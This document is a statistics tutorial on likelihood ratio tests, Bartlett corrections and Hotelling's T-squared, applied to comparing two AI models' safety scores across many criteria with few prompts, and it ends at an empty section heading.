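# Likelihood ratio tests for comparing two AI models across many benchmarks with few prompts

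## The likelihood ratio test and two ways benchmark data are laid out

A likelihood ratio test is a way to choose between a general statistical model of some data and a restricted version of it. The analyst fits both, compares the highest probability each can assign to the data, and rejects the restricted version if its probability is much lower. In 1938 Samuel Wilks showed that the cut-off for large samples can be taken from the chi-square distribution, which is still the standard method.

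The test suits a common problem in AI safety evaluation. A developer scores two models, such as the current release and a candidate to replace it, on toxicity, privacy leakage, harmful advice and a dozen or more other measures. Prompts are scarce, often because a person has to write or grade each one. Before going through the scores one by one, the developer wants to know whether the models differ on any measure at all.

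If the developer runs twenty separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the scores are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A stricter cut-off for each test fixes this, but it can miss a candidate that is slightly worse on every benchmark. The likelihood ratio test combines the evidence into one number. However, the developer has many scores and few prompts, so the standard cut-off for that number is unreliable, because it depends on Wilks's argument, which assumes few scores and many prompts.

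A *prompt* is one test input, and $n$ is the number of prompts that both models answer. A *criterion* is one response variable, such as toxicity, with a score on every prompt, and $m$ is the number of criteria. A *benchmark* is a set of prompts with its own score, and $K$ is the number of benchmarks.

### Size, power and p-values

The null hypothesis is the claim that the test evaluates. Here it is the joint null hypothesis that the two models do not differ on any criterion or benchmark.

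Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 30 prompts and picks the safer answer each time. The null hypothesis is that each model wins with probability one half, and the evaluator rejects it if model A wins at least 21 times or at most 9. If the null hypothesis is true, the binomial probability of such a result is 4.3%. This actual probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is the *size* of the test. Here it is slightly below the *nominal level* of 5% that the evaluator was aiming for.

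*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given difference exists. If model A gives the safer answer 70% of the time, the rule above detects the difference with probability 59%, so about four in ten such evaluations would miss this large difference. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 21 wins it is again 4.3%, because 21 is the rule's threshold.

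*Calibration* means choosing the cut-off, or computing the p-value, so that the size is at most the nominal level. It comes before any discussion of power because a test with a size of 20% will look sensitive partly due to false alarms.

### The statistic and Wilks's theorem

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability (or probability density) that it gives to the observed data. The likelihood ratio statistic is

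$$W=-2\log\frac{\text{best likelihood under the null hypothesis}}{\text{best likelihood without it}}.$$

The ratio cannot exceed 1, so $W$ is never negative, and large values count against the null hypothesis. Strimmer Lab's *Likelihood-based confidence interval and likelihood ratio*, a chapter of online course notes, works through an example with the same numbers as the judge's 21 wins in 30. With $\bar x$ for the observed proportion and $p_0$ for the hypothetical one, the statistic is

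$$W=2n\left[\bar x\log\frac{\bar x}{p_0}+(1-\bar x)\log\frac{1-\bar x}{1-p_0}\right],$$

which comes to 4.94 for $\bar x=0.7$ and $p_0=0.5$.

Judging whether 4.94 is large requires the chi-square distribution. A chi-square variable with $f$ degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of $f$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean $f$, variance $2f$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2f}$. The sum has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 with one degree of freedom, and of exceeding 31.4 with twenty.

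By Wilks's theorem, $W$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution when the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters the null hypothesis fixes. The judge's data give $W = 4.94$, above the cut-off of 3.84, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. But the chi-square p-value is 0.026 and the exact one was 0.043, so the approximation is already inaccurate with thirty prompts and a single parameter.

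The theorem needs conditions. MIT's *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015), a set of lecture notes, lists the main ones. The observations are independent draws from one distribution, the log-likelihood has continuous derivatives, and the null hypothesis is a smooth, lower-dimensional part of the full model. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks in each direction, must also be positive definite, and this rules out redundant parameters. (The same notes pass on a suspicion that Wilks's original proof was not rigorous. Later authors supplied others.)

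Another condition is that the true parameter does not lie on the edge of its permitted range. Chernoff's *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* covers a one-sided null hypothesis whose true value lies exactly on the boundary. The statistic is then zero half the time and behaves like a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom the other half. This happens when a developer tests only whether the candidate is worse and the two models are in fact equal. The correct 5% cut-off is 2.71, and the usual 3.84 gives a false positive rate of 2.5%.

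The usual degrees of freedom also depend on the density being smooth. Hogg (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*, found certain hypotheses about nonregular densities for which $W$ has exactly twice the usual degrees of freedom. The standard example of a nonregular density is a uniform distribution with an unknown upper end. Testing that one parameter with a cut-off of 3.84 would give a size of nearly 15% instead of 5%.

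The theorem describes what happens "as $n$ grows", which implicitly requires the number of parameters to stay fixed. This condition is easy to overlook, and it causes the trouble in model comparisons.

### Why the chi-square distribution appears

Near its peak, a smooth log-likelihood looks like an upside-down parabola. The statistic $W$ is twice the drop from the overall peak to the highest point that the null hypothesis allows. MIT's *A likelihood ratio test for nested composite hypotheses* (2003) turns this picture into a proof by changing coordinates. First rescale the parameters so that the parabola curves equally in every direction. Then rotate them so that the null hypothesis becomes the statement that the last $f$ coordinates are zero. The drop is now half the squared distance from the peak to the null hypothesis, so $W$ is a sum of $f$ squares:

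$$W\approx Z_1^2+Z_2^2+\dots+Z_f^2.$$

Each $Z_j$ is a sum of contributions from $n$ independent observations, divided by $\sqrt n$, so it is nearly standard normal by the central limit theorem. The sum of the squares of $f$ such variables is therefore nearly a chi-square variable.

This argument uses two approximations, the parabola and the normal distribution. Both are exact if the data are normal with a known covariance matrix, and then $W$ has its chi-square distribution for every $n$. Neither is exact in the judge's example, where the parabola alone would give $n(\bar x-p_0)^2/\{\bar x(1-\bar x)\}=5.71$, while the true statistic is 4.94.

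The error in the size shrinks at a rate of order $1/n$ for smooth continuous models, but the rate can be as slow as $1/\sqrt n$ for data in categories. *Non-Asymptotic Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of a Discrete Distribution* (Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund, 2018) proves an explicit bound with this slower rate for a distribution in which every category has a nonzero probability. Categories are harder because the size can change only in jumps. When the judge counts wins, relaxing the rule from 21 wins to 20 (and from 9 to 10) raises the size from 4.3% to 9.9%, and no cut-off lies in between.

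Anastasiou and Reinert, in *Bounds for the Asymptotic Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*, gave the first explicit finite-sample bound for general models on the distance between $W$ and its chi-square limit. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when the number of parameters is fixed. If the number of parameters and the degrees of freedom both grow, it still goes to zero as long as they grow more slowly than $n^{1/23}$. They caution that they did not optimise the constants, and their simulations suggest that the number of parameters can grow much faster than the bound allows, so the bound is not a practical guide to how many criteria a given set of prompts can support.

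### Shared prompts and separate prompts

Safety scores come in two layouts, and the likelihood ratio test behaves differently in each. In the *shared-prompt layout*, every prompt has a score on all $m$ criteria. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean worse behaviour.

| Prompt | Toxicity, A / B | Privacy leakage, A / B | Harmful advice, A / B | Differences, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
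| 1 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.40 | (0.10, 0.00, 0.05) |
| 2 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.85 | (0.05, 0.10, −0.05) |
| 3 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.15 | (0.05, −0.05, 0.05) |

Each row gives a vector of $m$ differences. The differences within a row tend to be correlated, since a toxic answer may well contain harmful advice too.

In the *separate-prompt layout*, each of the $K$ benchmarks has its own $n$ prompts, and each prompt has one score. There are $N=nK$ prompts in total.

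| Benchmark | Prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | T1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity | T2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Privacy leakage | P1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Privacy leakage | P2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Harmful advice | H1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Harmful advice | H2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Both tables contain a column of differences, and the reason is prompt difficulty. In the first table prompt 2 draws high toxicity from both models and prompt 3 draws little from either. Write model A's score on prompt $i$ as $a_i=\mu_A+u_i+e_i$ and model B's as $b_i=\mu_B+u_i+e_i'$, where $u_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt and $e_i$, $e_i'$ are noise peculiar to each answer. Subtraction gives

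$$a_i-b_i=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(e_i-e_i'),$$

and the difficulty has gone. Suppose difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise one of 0.1. With 50 prompts, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.02. If the analyst gave each model its own 50 prompts, the standard error would be 0.045, and matching the paired result would take 250 prompts per model.

Subtraction removes only the difficulty that both models share. If hard prompts also widen the gap between the models, that variation stays in the differences. The correlation between criteria also stays in the differences.

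After subtraction, the joint null hypothesis is that every average difference is zero. For a single column of normally distributed differences with unknown variance, the same algebra that Strimmer Lab uses for two groups gives

$$W=n\log\left(1+\frac{t^2}{n-1}\right),$$

where $t$ is the ordinary paired t-statistic, the average difference divided by its estimated standard error. In the separate-prompt layout the benchmarks are independent, so their log-likelihoods add up. The joint statistic is the sum of $K$ such terms and has $f=K$ degrees of freedom. In the shared-prompt layout the analyst cannot simply add the columns, because they are correlated. The test has $f=m$ degrees of freedom, but it also requires an estimate of every variance and every covariance between criteria, $m(m+1)/2$ quantities in all, from the same $n$ prompts.

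### The Bartlett correction

For finite $n$ the mean of $W$ under the null hypothesis usually differs from $f$. In smooth models it has the form

$$E[W]=f\left(1+\frac{c}{n}\right)+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $c$ depends on the testing problem and not on $n$. The British statistician Maurice Bartlett proposed dividing the statistic by $1+c/n$, which brings its mean back to about $f$, and then using the chi-square cut-off as before. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) writes the corrected statistic as $W'=fW/E[W]$, which comes to the same thing.

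Besides correcting the mean, the same factor brings the variance and all the higher cumulants (numbers that describe a distribution's shape) into line with the chi-square distribution to the same order of accuracy. *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model* (2023) attributes this result to the statistician D. N. Lawley. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) calls the idea "embarrassingly simple" and its success surprising. Statisticians long put the remaining error in the test's size at order $n^{-3/2}$, until Barndorff-Nielsen and Hall (1988) showed in *On the Level-Error after Bartlett Adjustment of the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* that it is of order $n^{-2}$.

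Lawley's general formula for $c$ requires expected values of derivatives of the log-likelihood up to the fourth order. If that is too laborious, the analyst can simulate data under the null hypothesis and average the resulting values of $W$. $c$ may also depend on unknown parameters. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) notes this for logistic models, where the analyst has to estimate $c$ from the fit under the null hypothesis.

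Normally distributed paired differences are easier to handle because the correction doesn't depend on unknown parameters. To test whether $m$ averages are all zero, He, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon*, multiply $W$ by $1-(1+m/2)/n$, which corresponds to $c=1+m/2$. For one criterion and 20 prompts, the t-distribution gives the exact size of the test, which is 5.9% with the plain chi-square cut-off and 5.0% with the corrected one.

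### How a small bias accumulates

An error of 5.9% in place of 5% would worry few evaluators. It gets worse with many components, and the reason is arithmetic. If each of $f$ components has mean $1+c/n$ instead of 1, their sum exceeds its supposed mean by $fc/n$. The standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{2f}$. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

$$\delta=\frac{fc/n}{\sqrt{2f}}=\frac{c}{n}\sqrt{\frac f2}.$$

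So even with a constant $c$, the bias grows relative to the random spread as the number of components increases. With a hundred times as many components, the bias is ten times as large relative to the spread.

In the separate-prompt layout with normal scores, each benchmark contributes its own one-column test, for which $c=1+\tfrac12=1.5$, however many other benchmarks there are. In the shared-prompt layout, $c=1+m/2$ grows with the number of criteria, because each new criterion adds covariances to estimate from the same prompts. For large $m$, $\delta$ therefore grows like $m^{3/2}/n$. For $n=100$ prompts (per benchmark in the separate layout), the formulas give the following.

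| Components $f$ | Standard deviation $\sqrt{2f}$ | Excess, separate prompts ($c=1.5$) | $\delta$ | Excess, shared prompts ($c=1+f/2$) | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 7.75 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 4.80 | 0.62 |

With many components, the chi-square distribution is close to normal, so the size is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $1.645-\delta$, or about 15% for $\delta=0.62$. The true size is higher because the formula leaves out the smaller terms. An exact calculation for 30 criteria and 100 shared prompts gives an excess of 6.1 and a size near 20%. With 100 separate prompts per benchmark, reaching $\delta=0.62$ would take about 3,400 benchmarks.

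However, using separate prompts is not always safe. Few benchmarks can include 100 prompts, and $\delta$ depends on the number per benchmark, not on the total $N$. With 100 benchmarks of 20 prompts each, the excess is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 14.1, so $\delta=0.53$ and the size is roughly 13%, even though the evaluator has collected 2,000 prompts. Pass-or-fail scores have a different $c$, which can depend on the failure rate. Where $c$ is negative, the same accumulation makes the test too conservative and reduces its power.

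The Bartlett correction removes the excess of order $1/n$ but leaves smaller errors, which also accumulate. *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2020) shows this for a different problem, testing how many hidden factors lie behind $m$ measured variables. The simplest version, with no hidden factors under the null hypothesis, has about $m^2/2$ degrees of freedom and a $c$ of about $m/3$. The excess is therefore about $m^3/(6n)$ and the standard deviation about $m$, so the plain chi-square approximation should hold only while $m^2/n$ is small, and the paper proves this condition. With the correction, $m^3/n^2$ must be small instead. For 1,000 observations and 30 variables, this lowers the relevant ratio from 0.9 to 0.027, but at 100 variables the ratio with the correction is 1.

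## Forty shared prompts scored on twenty safety criteria

Suppose a developer runs both models on the same 40 prompts and scores every answer on 20 criteria. Subtracting model B's scores from model A's gives 40 difference vectors, $d_1,\dots,d_{40}$, each with 20 entries. The developer treats these vectors as independent draws from a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and unknown covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The joint null hypothesis is $\mu=0$.

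The data consist of 800 numbers, and $\Sigma$ alone contains 210 unknown variances and covariances, so Wilks's theorem gives little assurance that the chi-square approximation is accurate here. However, the exact distribution of the likelihood ratio statistic is known in this case, which is rare, so anyone can calculate the approximation's error without simulating.

### Hotelling's T-squared

For a single criterion the usual statistic is the paired t-statistic, or its square. In 1931 the American statistician Harold Hotelling extended the square to several variables at once:

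$$T^2=n\,\bar d^{\,\top}S^{-1}\bar d,\qquad S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)(d_i-\bar d)^\top .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the vector of average differences and $S$ is the estimated covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of $S$ does what dividing by the variance does for one criterion, and it also allows for correlation. With two criteria, whose separate t-statistics are $t_1$ and $t_2$ and whose differences have correlation $r$, the formula becomes

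$$T^2=\frac{t_1^2+t_2^2-2r\,t_1t_2}{1-r^2}.$$

When $t_1=t_2=2$ and the criteria are uncorrelated, $T^2=8$. If $r=0.6$, $T^2$ falls to 5 because the second criterion largely repeats the first. If $r=0.6$ but $t_2=-2$, $T^2$ is 20 because two scores that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions, which is hard to attribute to chance. With 40 prompts and two criteria, the correct 5% cut-off is 6.7, so the test rejects in the first and third cases but not the second.

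$T^2$ is also the squared t-statistic of the weighted combination of the 20 criteria on which the two models look most different. For any weights $w$, the squared t-statistic of the combined score cannot exceed $T^2$, and weights proportional to $S^{-1}\bar d$ reach it exactly. This follows from the generalised Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Shalabh uses to build confidence intervals in *Generalized T² Statistics*, a chapter of lecture notes. With 20 weights to choose and only 40 prompts, some weighted score will show a large difference even between identical models, which explains most of the problems that come up later.

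The likelihood ratio statistic is a function of $T^2$. Shalabh's derivation starts from the fact that the maximised normal likelihood depends on the data only through the determinant of the estimated covariance matrix. Without the null hypothesis, the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ measures spread around the observed averages. Under the null hypothesis, the estimate $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures spread around zero, so $\hat\Sigma_0=\hat\Sigma+\bar d\bar d^{\,\top}$. The likelihood ratio, raised to the power $2/n$, is

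$$\frac{|\hat\Sigma|}{|\hat\Sigma_0|}=\frac{1}{1+T^2/(n-1)},$$

where the equality follows from a standard rule for determinants. Taking minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives

$$W=n\log\left(1+\frac{T^2}{n-1}\right).$$

For one criterion, this is the earlier formula for the paired t-statistic. $W$ rises with $T^2$, so the two statistics always rank data sets in the same order, and tests based on them can differ only in their cut-offs.

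### The exact distribution and the 35% false alarm rate

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hotelling test* gives the exact law. If the differences are normal and the null hypothesis is true, then

$$F=\frac{n-m}{(n-1)\,m}\,T^2$$

follows an F distribution with $m$ and $n-m$ degrees of freedom. An F variable is the ratio of two independent chi-square variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. Shalabh proves the result by rotating the axes so that the first one points along the vector of averages, after rescaling the criteria so that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The numerator is then the squared length of that vector, which has $m$ degrees of freedom. The denominator is the spread along the same direction that the other $m-1$ directions cannot account for. Estimating spread starts with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and the other directions use up $m-1$ of them, which leaves $n-m$.

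This distribution contains no unknown quantities. It does not depend on the variances of the 20 criteria or the correlations among them. The units do not matter either, since rescaling a criterion leaves $T^2$ unchanged.

For $n=40$ and $m=20$ the arithmetic is unusually simple, because $T^2/39$ is itself the F variable, with 20 and 20 degrees of freedom, and $W=40\log(1+F)$. Its exact mean and standard deviation reduce to short sums:

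$$E[W]=40\left(\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{11}+\dots+\tfrac1{19}\right)\approx 28.8,\qquad \text{SD}[W]=40\sqrt{\tfrac1{10^2}+\tfrac1{11^2}+\dots+\tfrac1{19^2}}\approx 9.3.$$

The chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom has a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 6.3 and a 5% cut-off of 31.4. A typical value of $W$ for two equally safe models is therefore not far below the cut-off, which $W$ should exceed one time in twenty.

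A normal approximation to $\log F$ is enough to find the test's size. $W$ exceeds 31.4 when $F$ exceeds $e^{31.4/40}-1=1.193$, or when $\log F$ exceeds 0.176. The numerator and denominator of $F$ have the same degrees of freedom, so the distribution of $\log F$ is symmetric around zero. The logarithm of a chi-square variable with 20 degrees of freedom has a variance of about 0.105, and $\log F$ has twice that variance, about 0.21, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.46. The cut-off is therefore only 0.38 standard deviations above zero, and the probability of exceeding it is about 35%. An exact calculation gives 34.8%.

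The effect on a single evaluation can be just as large. Suppose the developer observes $W=38$. The chi-square distribution gives a p-value of 0.009, which most readers would take as strong evidence that the models differ, but the exact p-value is 0.16.

Comparing $T^2$ itself with the chi-square cut-off of 31.4 is worse, with a size of about 68%. The median of $F$ is 1 here, so the median of $T^2$ is 39, and more than half of all comparisons between equally safe models exceed the cut-off. The distribution of $T^2$ does approach the chi-square distribution as $n$ grows with $m$ fixed, as Shalabh's notes record, but 40 prompts are too few for 20 criteria. The error comes from inverting $S$. Sampling error makes some directions look less variable than they are, and inversion turns these small variances into large multipliers. On average $S^{-1}$ is too large by a factor of $(n-1)/(n-m-2)$, which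 is 2.17 here.

Another version of the statistic has the opposite problem and rejects too rarely. It measures spread around zero, the mean difference under the null hypothesis, and equals $nT^2/(n-1+T^2)$. Statisticians call this a score statistic and $T^2$ a Wald statistic. Under the null hypothesis, the score statistic has a mean of exactly 20, the same as the chi-square distribution, but it can never exceed $n=40$ and its standard deviation is only 4.4. With the chi-square cut-off, its false-alarm rate is 0.3%, and it would miss many real differences.

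These statistics are all increasing functions of one another, so each test just uses a different cut-off for $W$. The table below comes from the F distribution.

| Test, nominal level 5% | Rejects when $W$ exceeds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $T^2$ with chi-square cut-off | 23.6 | 68% |
| $W$ with chi-square cut-off | 31.4 | 35% |
| $W$ with Bartlett correction | 43.3 | 7.1% |
| $W$ with normal approximation | 44.0 | 6.4% |
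| Exact F cut-off | 45.6 | 5.0% |
| Score version with chi-square cut-off | 61.5 | 0.3% |

The Bartlett factor $1-(1+m/2)/n$ is 0.725 here, and it removes most of the error. The normal approximation doesn't use the chi-square distribution and rejects when $W$ is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. Its row in the table uses the exact standard deviation, 9.3. The simpler large-sample formula $\sqrt{2mn/(n-m)}$ gives 8.9, which makes the size about 7%.

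Raising the number of criteria to 30 makes the corrected test unreliable too. With the same 40 prompts, its size is 18%, compared with 82% for the plain chi-square test.

### How many criteria a given number of prompts supports

Forty prompts are too few to test 20 criteria with a chi-square cut-off. He et al. worked out how fast the number of criteria $m$ can grow with the number of prompts $n$ before the chi-square approximation fails. For the test that all averages are zero, the size converges to the nominal level if and only if $m/n^{2/3}$ tends to zero. With the Bartlett correction, the condition is that $m/n^{4/5}$ tends to zero.

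Both exponents follow from expanding the exact mean of $W$:

$$E[W]\approx m+\frac{m^2}{2n}+\frac{m^3}{3n^2}+\dots$$

The leading error, divided by the chi-square standard deviation $\sqrt{2m}$, grows like $m^{3/2}/n$, which vanishes only if $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$. The Bartlett factor cancels the leading error and part of the next one, leaving about $m^3/(12n^2)$. Divided by $\sqrt{2m}$, this remainder is proportional to $m^{5/2}/n^2$, which vanishes only if $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{4/5}$.

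The plain test has a much larger error at its boundary than the corrected test has at its own. If $m=n^{2/3}$ as both grow, the plain test's leading error settles at $1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.35$ standard deviations, and its size settles near 10% however many prompts the developer adds. If $m=n^{4/5}$, the corrected test's leftover error settles at only 0.06 standard deviations, and its size tends to about 5.6%.

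He et al. tested the boundaries on simulated normal data. They set $m$ to a power of $n$, raised the exponent step by step, and recorded how often each test rejected a true null hypothesis. The rejection rates began to depart from the nominal level near the exponents the theory predicts. For hypotheses about the covariance matrix, they found stricter exponents, $1/2$ and $2/3$, because such a hypothesis fixes on the order of $m^2$ parameters instead of $m$.

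The exponent $2/3$ had appeared long before in Portnoy's (1988) *Asymptotic Behavior of Likelihood Methods for Exponential Families*, which studied a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson. Portnoy showed that if $m/n^{2/3}$ tends to zero, then $(W-m)/\sqrt{2m}$ approaches a standard normal variable, as it would if $W$ had a chi-square distribution. His theorem covers simple hypotheses, which fix every parameter, but the 40-by-20 problem leaves the covariance matrix free.

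Portnoy's condition is also sufficient but not necessary. If the developer knew $\Sigma$, $W$ would follow the chi-square distribution exactly for any number of criteria. When the covariance matrix must be estimated from the same prompts, however, He and colleagues show that the limit cannot be relaxed. Portnoy found a stricter limit for the estimates themselves. Their normal approximation holds when $m^2/n$ tends to zero, and his example shows that even a single estimate may need this. Replacing the joint test with separate large-sample statements about parameters therefore does not necessarily avoid the problem.

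These results describe limits, so they do not give a safe number of criteria for a given evaluation. For $n=40$, $n^{2/3}$ is 11.7. Ten criteria is just below that, yet the plain chi-square test then has a size of 12%.

### Predicting the error

For practical use He and colleagues derived formulas for the bias, meaning the size minus the nominal level. For the plain chi-square test of $m$ averages, the leading term is

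$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(m+2)\sqrt m}{4n\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is the normal cut-off, 1.645 for a 5% test. The formula is the shift in the mean of $W$, measured in standard deviations, times the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. He and colleagues advise against the chi-square approximation when the predicted bias exceeds 0.01 to 0.02.

For $m=20$, the predicted bias is $3.59/n$, which falls to 0.02 at about 180 prompts and to 0.01 at about 360. Comparing these predictions with the exact F distribution shows how accurate the formula is.

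| Prompts $n$, with $m=20$ | Exact size, chi-square | Size predicted by the formula | Exact size, Bartlett correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.8% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| 60 | 19.1% | 11.0% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 11.4% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| 180 | 7.9% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| 360 | 6.3% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The formula underestimates the bias throughout. At 180 prompts it predicts 0.020, but the actual bias is 0.029, so an evaluator who wants to hold the bias to 0.02 needs more prompts than the formula gives. At 40 prompts its prediction of 14% is useful only as a warning, but the warning is correct because the predicted bias of 0.09 is far above the recommended limit.

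It fails at 40 prompts for three reasons. It counts only the leading part of the shift, 5.5, while the mean of $W$ is 8.8 too high. It ignores the increase in the standard deviation from 6.3 to 9.3. It also multiplies the shift by the height of the normal curve at the original cut-off, which treats the curve as flat from there to the shifted position, although it rises steeply towards its centre. Computing a normal tail probability from the actual mean and standard deviation avoids these errors. The cut-off of 31.4 is $(31.4-28.8)/9.3\approx0.29$ standard deviations above the mean, which gives a size of 39%. This is slightly too high because $W$ is not quite normal, but it is much closer to the true 35%.

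The last column shows that the Bartlett correction already brings the test's size below 6% with 60 prompts, while the plain test needs several hundred.

### The approximation is unnecessary for two models

The F distribution can replace the approximations as well as check them. A developer who compares two models and accepts the normal assumption should convert $T^2$ to $F$ and take the cut-off from the F distribution. For 40 prompts and 20 criteria, the 5% cut-off is 2.12, which corresponds to $T^2=82.8$ or $W=45.6$. The size is exactly 5% for every $n$ greater than $m$, so the developer does not need to estimate a Bartlett factor or decide whether 20 criteria are too many for the approximation.

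Hotelling's exact solution is seven years older than Wilks's theorem, but it is easy to miss because the general theory of likelihood ratio tests leads to the theorem, and software that fits two nested models commonly reports a chi-square p-value. The work on growing numbers of parameters is needed for problems without a convenient exact distribution, including comparisons with covariates or more than two models.

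Using the exact cut-off does not reduce any sensitivity that the test legitimately had. Tests based on $T^2$, $W$ and $F$ are the same test once each has the correct cut-off, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that it is uniformly most powerful among tests with an invariance property, which here means that the result does not depend on how the analyst rescales or recombines the criteria. A developer who expects the candidate to be slightly worse on every criterion may do better with a test aimed at that pattern, such as a t-test on the average of all 20 scores. Correct size also does not guarantee useful power, which falls as $m$ approaches $n$.

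### What the F law assumes

The prompts must be independent. If the developer writes ten scenarios and paraphrases each one four times, the 40 rows contain little more information than ten rows would. The formula would still return an F value with 20 and 20 degrees of freedom, but the p-value would be wrong. Averaging the paraphrases within each scenario restores independence but leaves $n=10$, and $T^2$ then does not exist because there are fewer scenarios than criteria.

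The vectors of differences must also be jointly normal. For large $n$, the central limit theorem makes the averages approximately normal, but the F law also depends on the distribution of $S$ and on the independence of $S$ and $\bar d$. With 20 criteria and 40 prompts, averaging does little to reduce the effect of non-normal differences on either one.

The theory suggesting that normality matters less than this offers little reassurance for evaluation data. Kariya (1981) proved in *A Robustness Property of Hotelling's T²-Test* that $T^2$ has the same null distribution throughout a broad class of distributions as it does under normality. Rotational symmetry is a natural source of such results. The F law still holds if rotating the data across prompts leaves the joint distribution of all $n$ difference vectors unchanged, but if the prompts are independent, only the normal distribution has that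 symmetry.

A weaker symmetry condition is easier to defend. If the two models behave alike, swapping their scores on any prompt reverses the sign of that prompt's vector but leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In *Extremal Probabilistic Problems and Hotelling's T² Test Under a Symmetry Condition*, Pinelis used a condition of this type, called orthant symmetry, to derive exact inequalities instead of large-sample limits. The sign-flip test is based on this condition, which does not require the scores to have a distribution of any particular shape.

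### Rare pass-or-fail failures

Many safety criteria are scored pass or fail, and a reasonably safe model rarely fails. The difference on a prompt is then 1 if only model A fails, −1 if only model B fails, and 0 otherwise. Almost all the differences on such a criterion are 0, so they don't resemble a sample from a normal distribution. This causes problems even before any p-values are calculated.

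Suppose each model fails each criterion on 2% of prompts, independently of the other model and of the other criteria. A prompt is discordant on a criterion if exactly one model fails, which happens with probability $2\times0.02\times0.98=3.9\%$. The probability that a criterion has no discordant prompt among 40 is about 20%, and in that case its column of differences is all zeros, so $S$ has no inverse and $T^2$ is undefined. The chance that all 20 criteria have at least one discordant prompt is about 1%. In practice the models will often fail on the same hard prompts, which makes discordant prompts rarer. $S$ also has no inverse if two criteria have the same prompt as their only discordant one, since one column is then a copy of the other or its negative.

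Dropping the empty columns makes the calculation possible, but the F distribution still does not apply, because the number of criteria then depends on the data and each remaining column has only a few nonzero entries.

Even one criterion shows the problem. If it has $k$ discordant prompts and model A is the one that fails on all of them, the squared t-statistic is

$$t^2=\frac{k(n-1)}{n-k}.$$

With $k=4$ and $n=40$ this is 4.33, and the t-distribution gives a p-value of 0.04. But if the models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favor either one, so all four favor the same model with probability $2\times(1/2)^4=12.5\%$. The t-test would therefore give a significant result in one of every eight evaluations with four discordant prompts, even though the models are equally safe. An exact two-sided test needs at least six discordant prompts in the same direction to give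 a p-value below 5%. In a joint test over 20 such criteria, these errors combine, and their direction is hard to predict because it depends on the failure rates and on how failures overlap.

Drug trials produce data of the same form. In *Multivariate Extensions of McNemar's Test for Drug Safety Evaluations*, Klingenberg and Agresti compared two doses of a drug given to the same people, recording several possible adverse events for each person at each dose. A person corresponds to a prompt, a dose to a model and an adverse event to a failed criterion. McNemar's test is the standard test for a single criterion and uses only the discordant pairs. They extended it to a vector of outcomes. When data are sparse because there are many variables or the event rates are close to zero, they recommend reshuffling the observed data to get a permutation distribution instead of using a large-sample formula.

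The choice of covariance estimate matters here too. Agresti and Klingenberg (2005), in *Multivariate tests comparing binomial probabilities, with application to safety studies for drugs*, found that a score-type statistic, which estimates the covariance matrix under the null hypothesis, performs much better than a Wald statistic, which uses the ordinary sample covariance matrix. The same choice separated the 68% and 0.3% rows of the earlier table. Agresti and Klingenberg also warn that large-sample inference is often inadequate for both statistics, and they offer exact permutation tests as the alternative.

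Permutation does not solve every problem with sparse data. Touloumis's *Improved Multivariate Extensions of McNemar's Test* revisits the multivariate versions of the test because sparse or imbalanced data cause problems for the existing ones. Whatever reference distribution the analyst uses, a criterion with no discordant prompts provides no evidence about which model is safer, and one with a single discordant prompt provides very little. When failures are rare, the developer can test whether the overall pattern is surprising, but finding out which model leaks private data more often takes more prompts that make at least one of them leak.

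## Comparisons with covariates or more than two models

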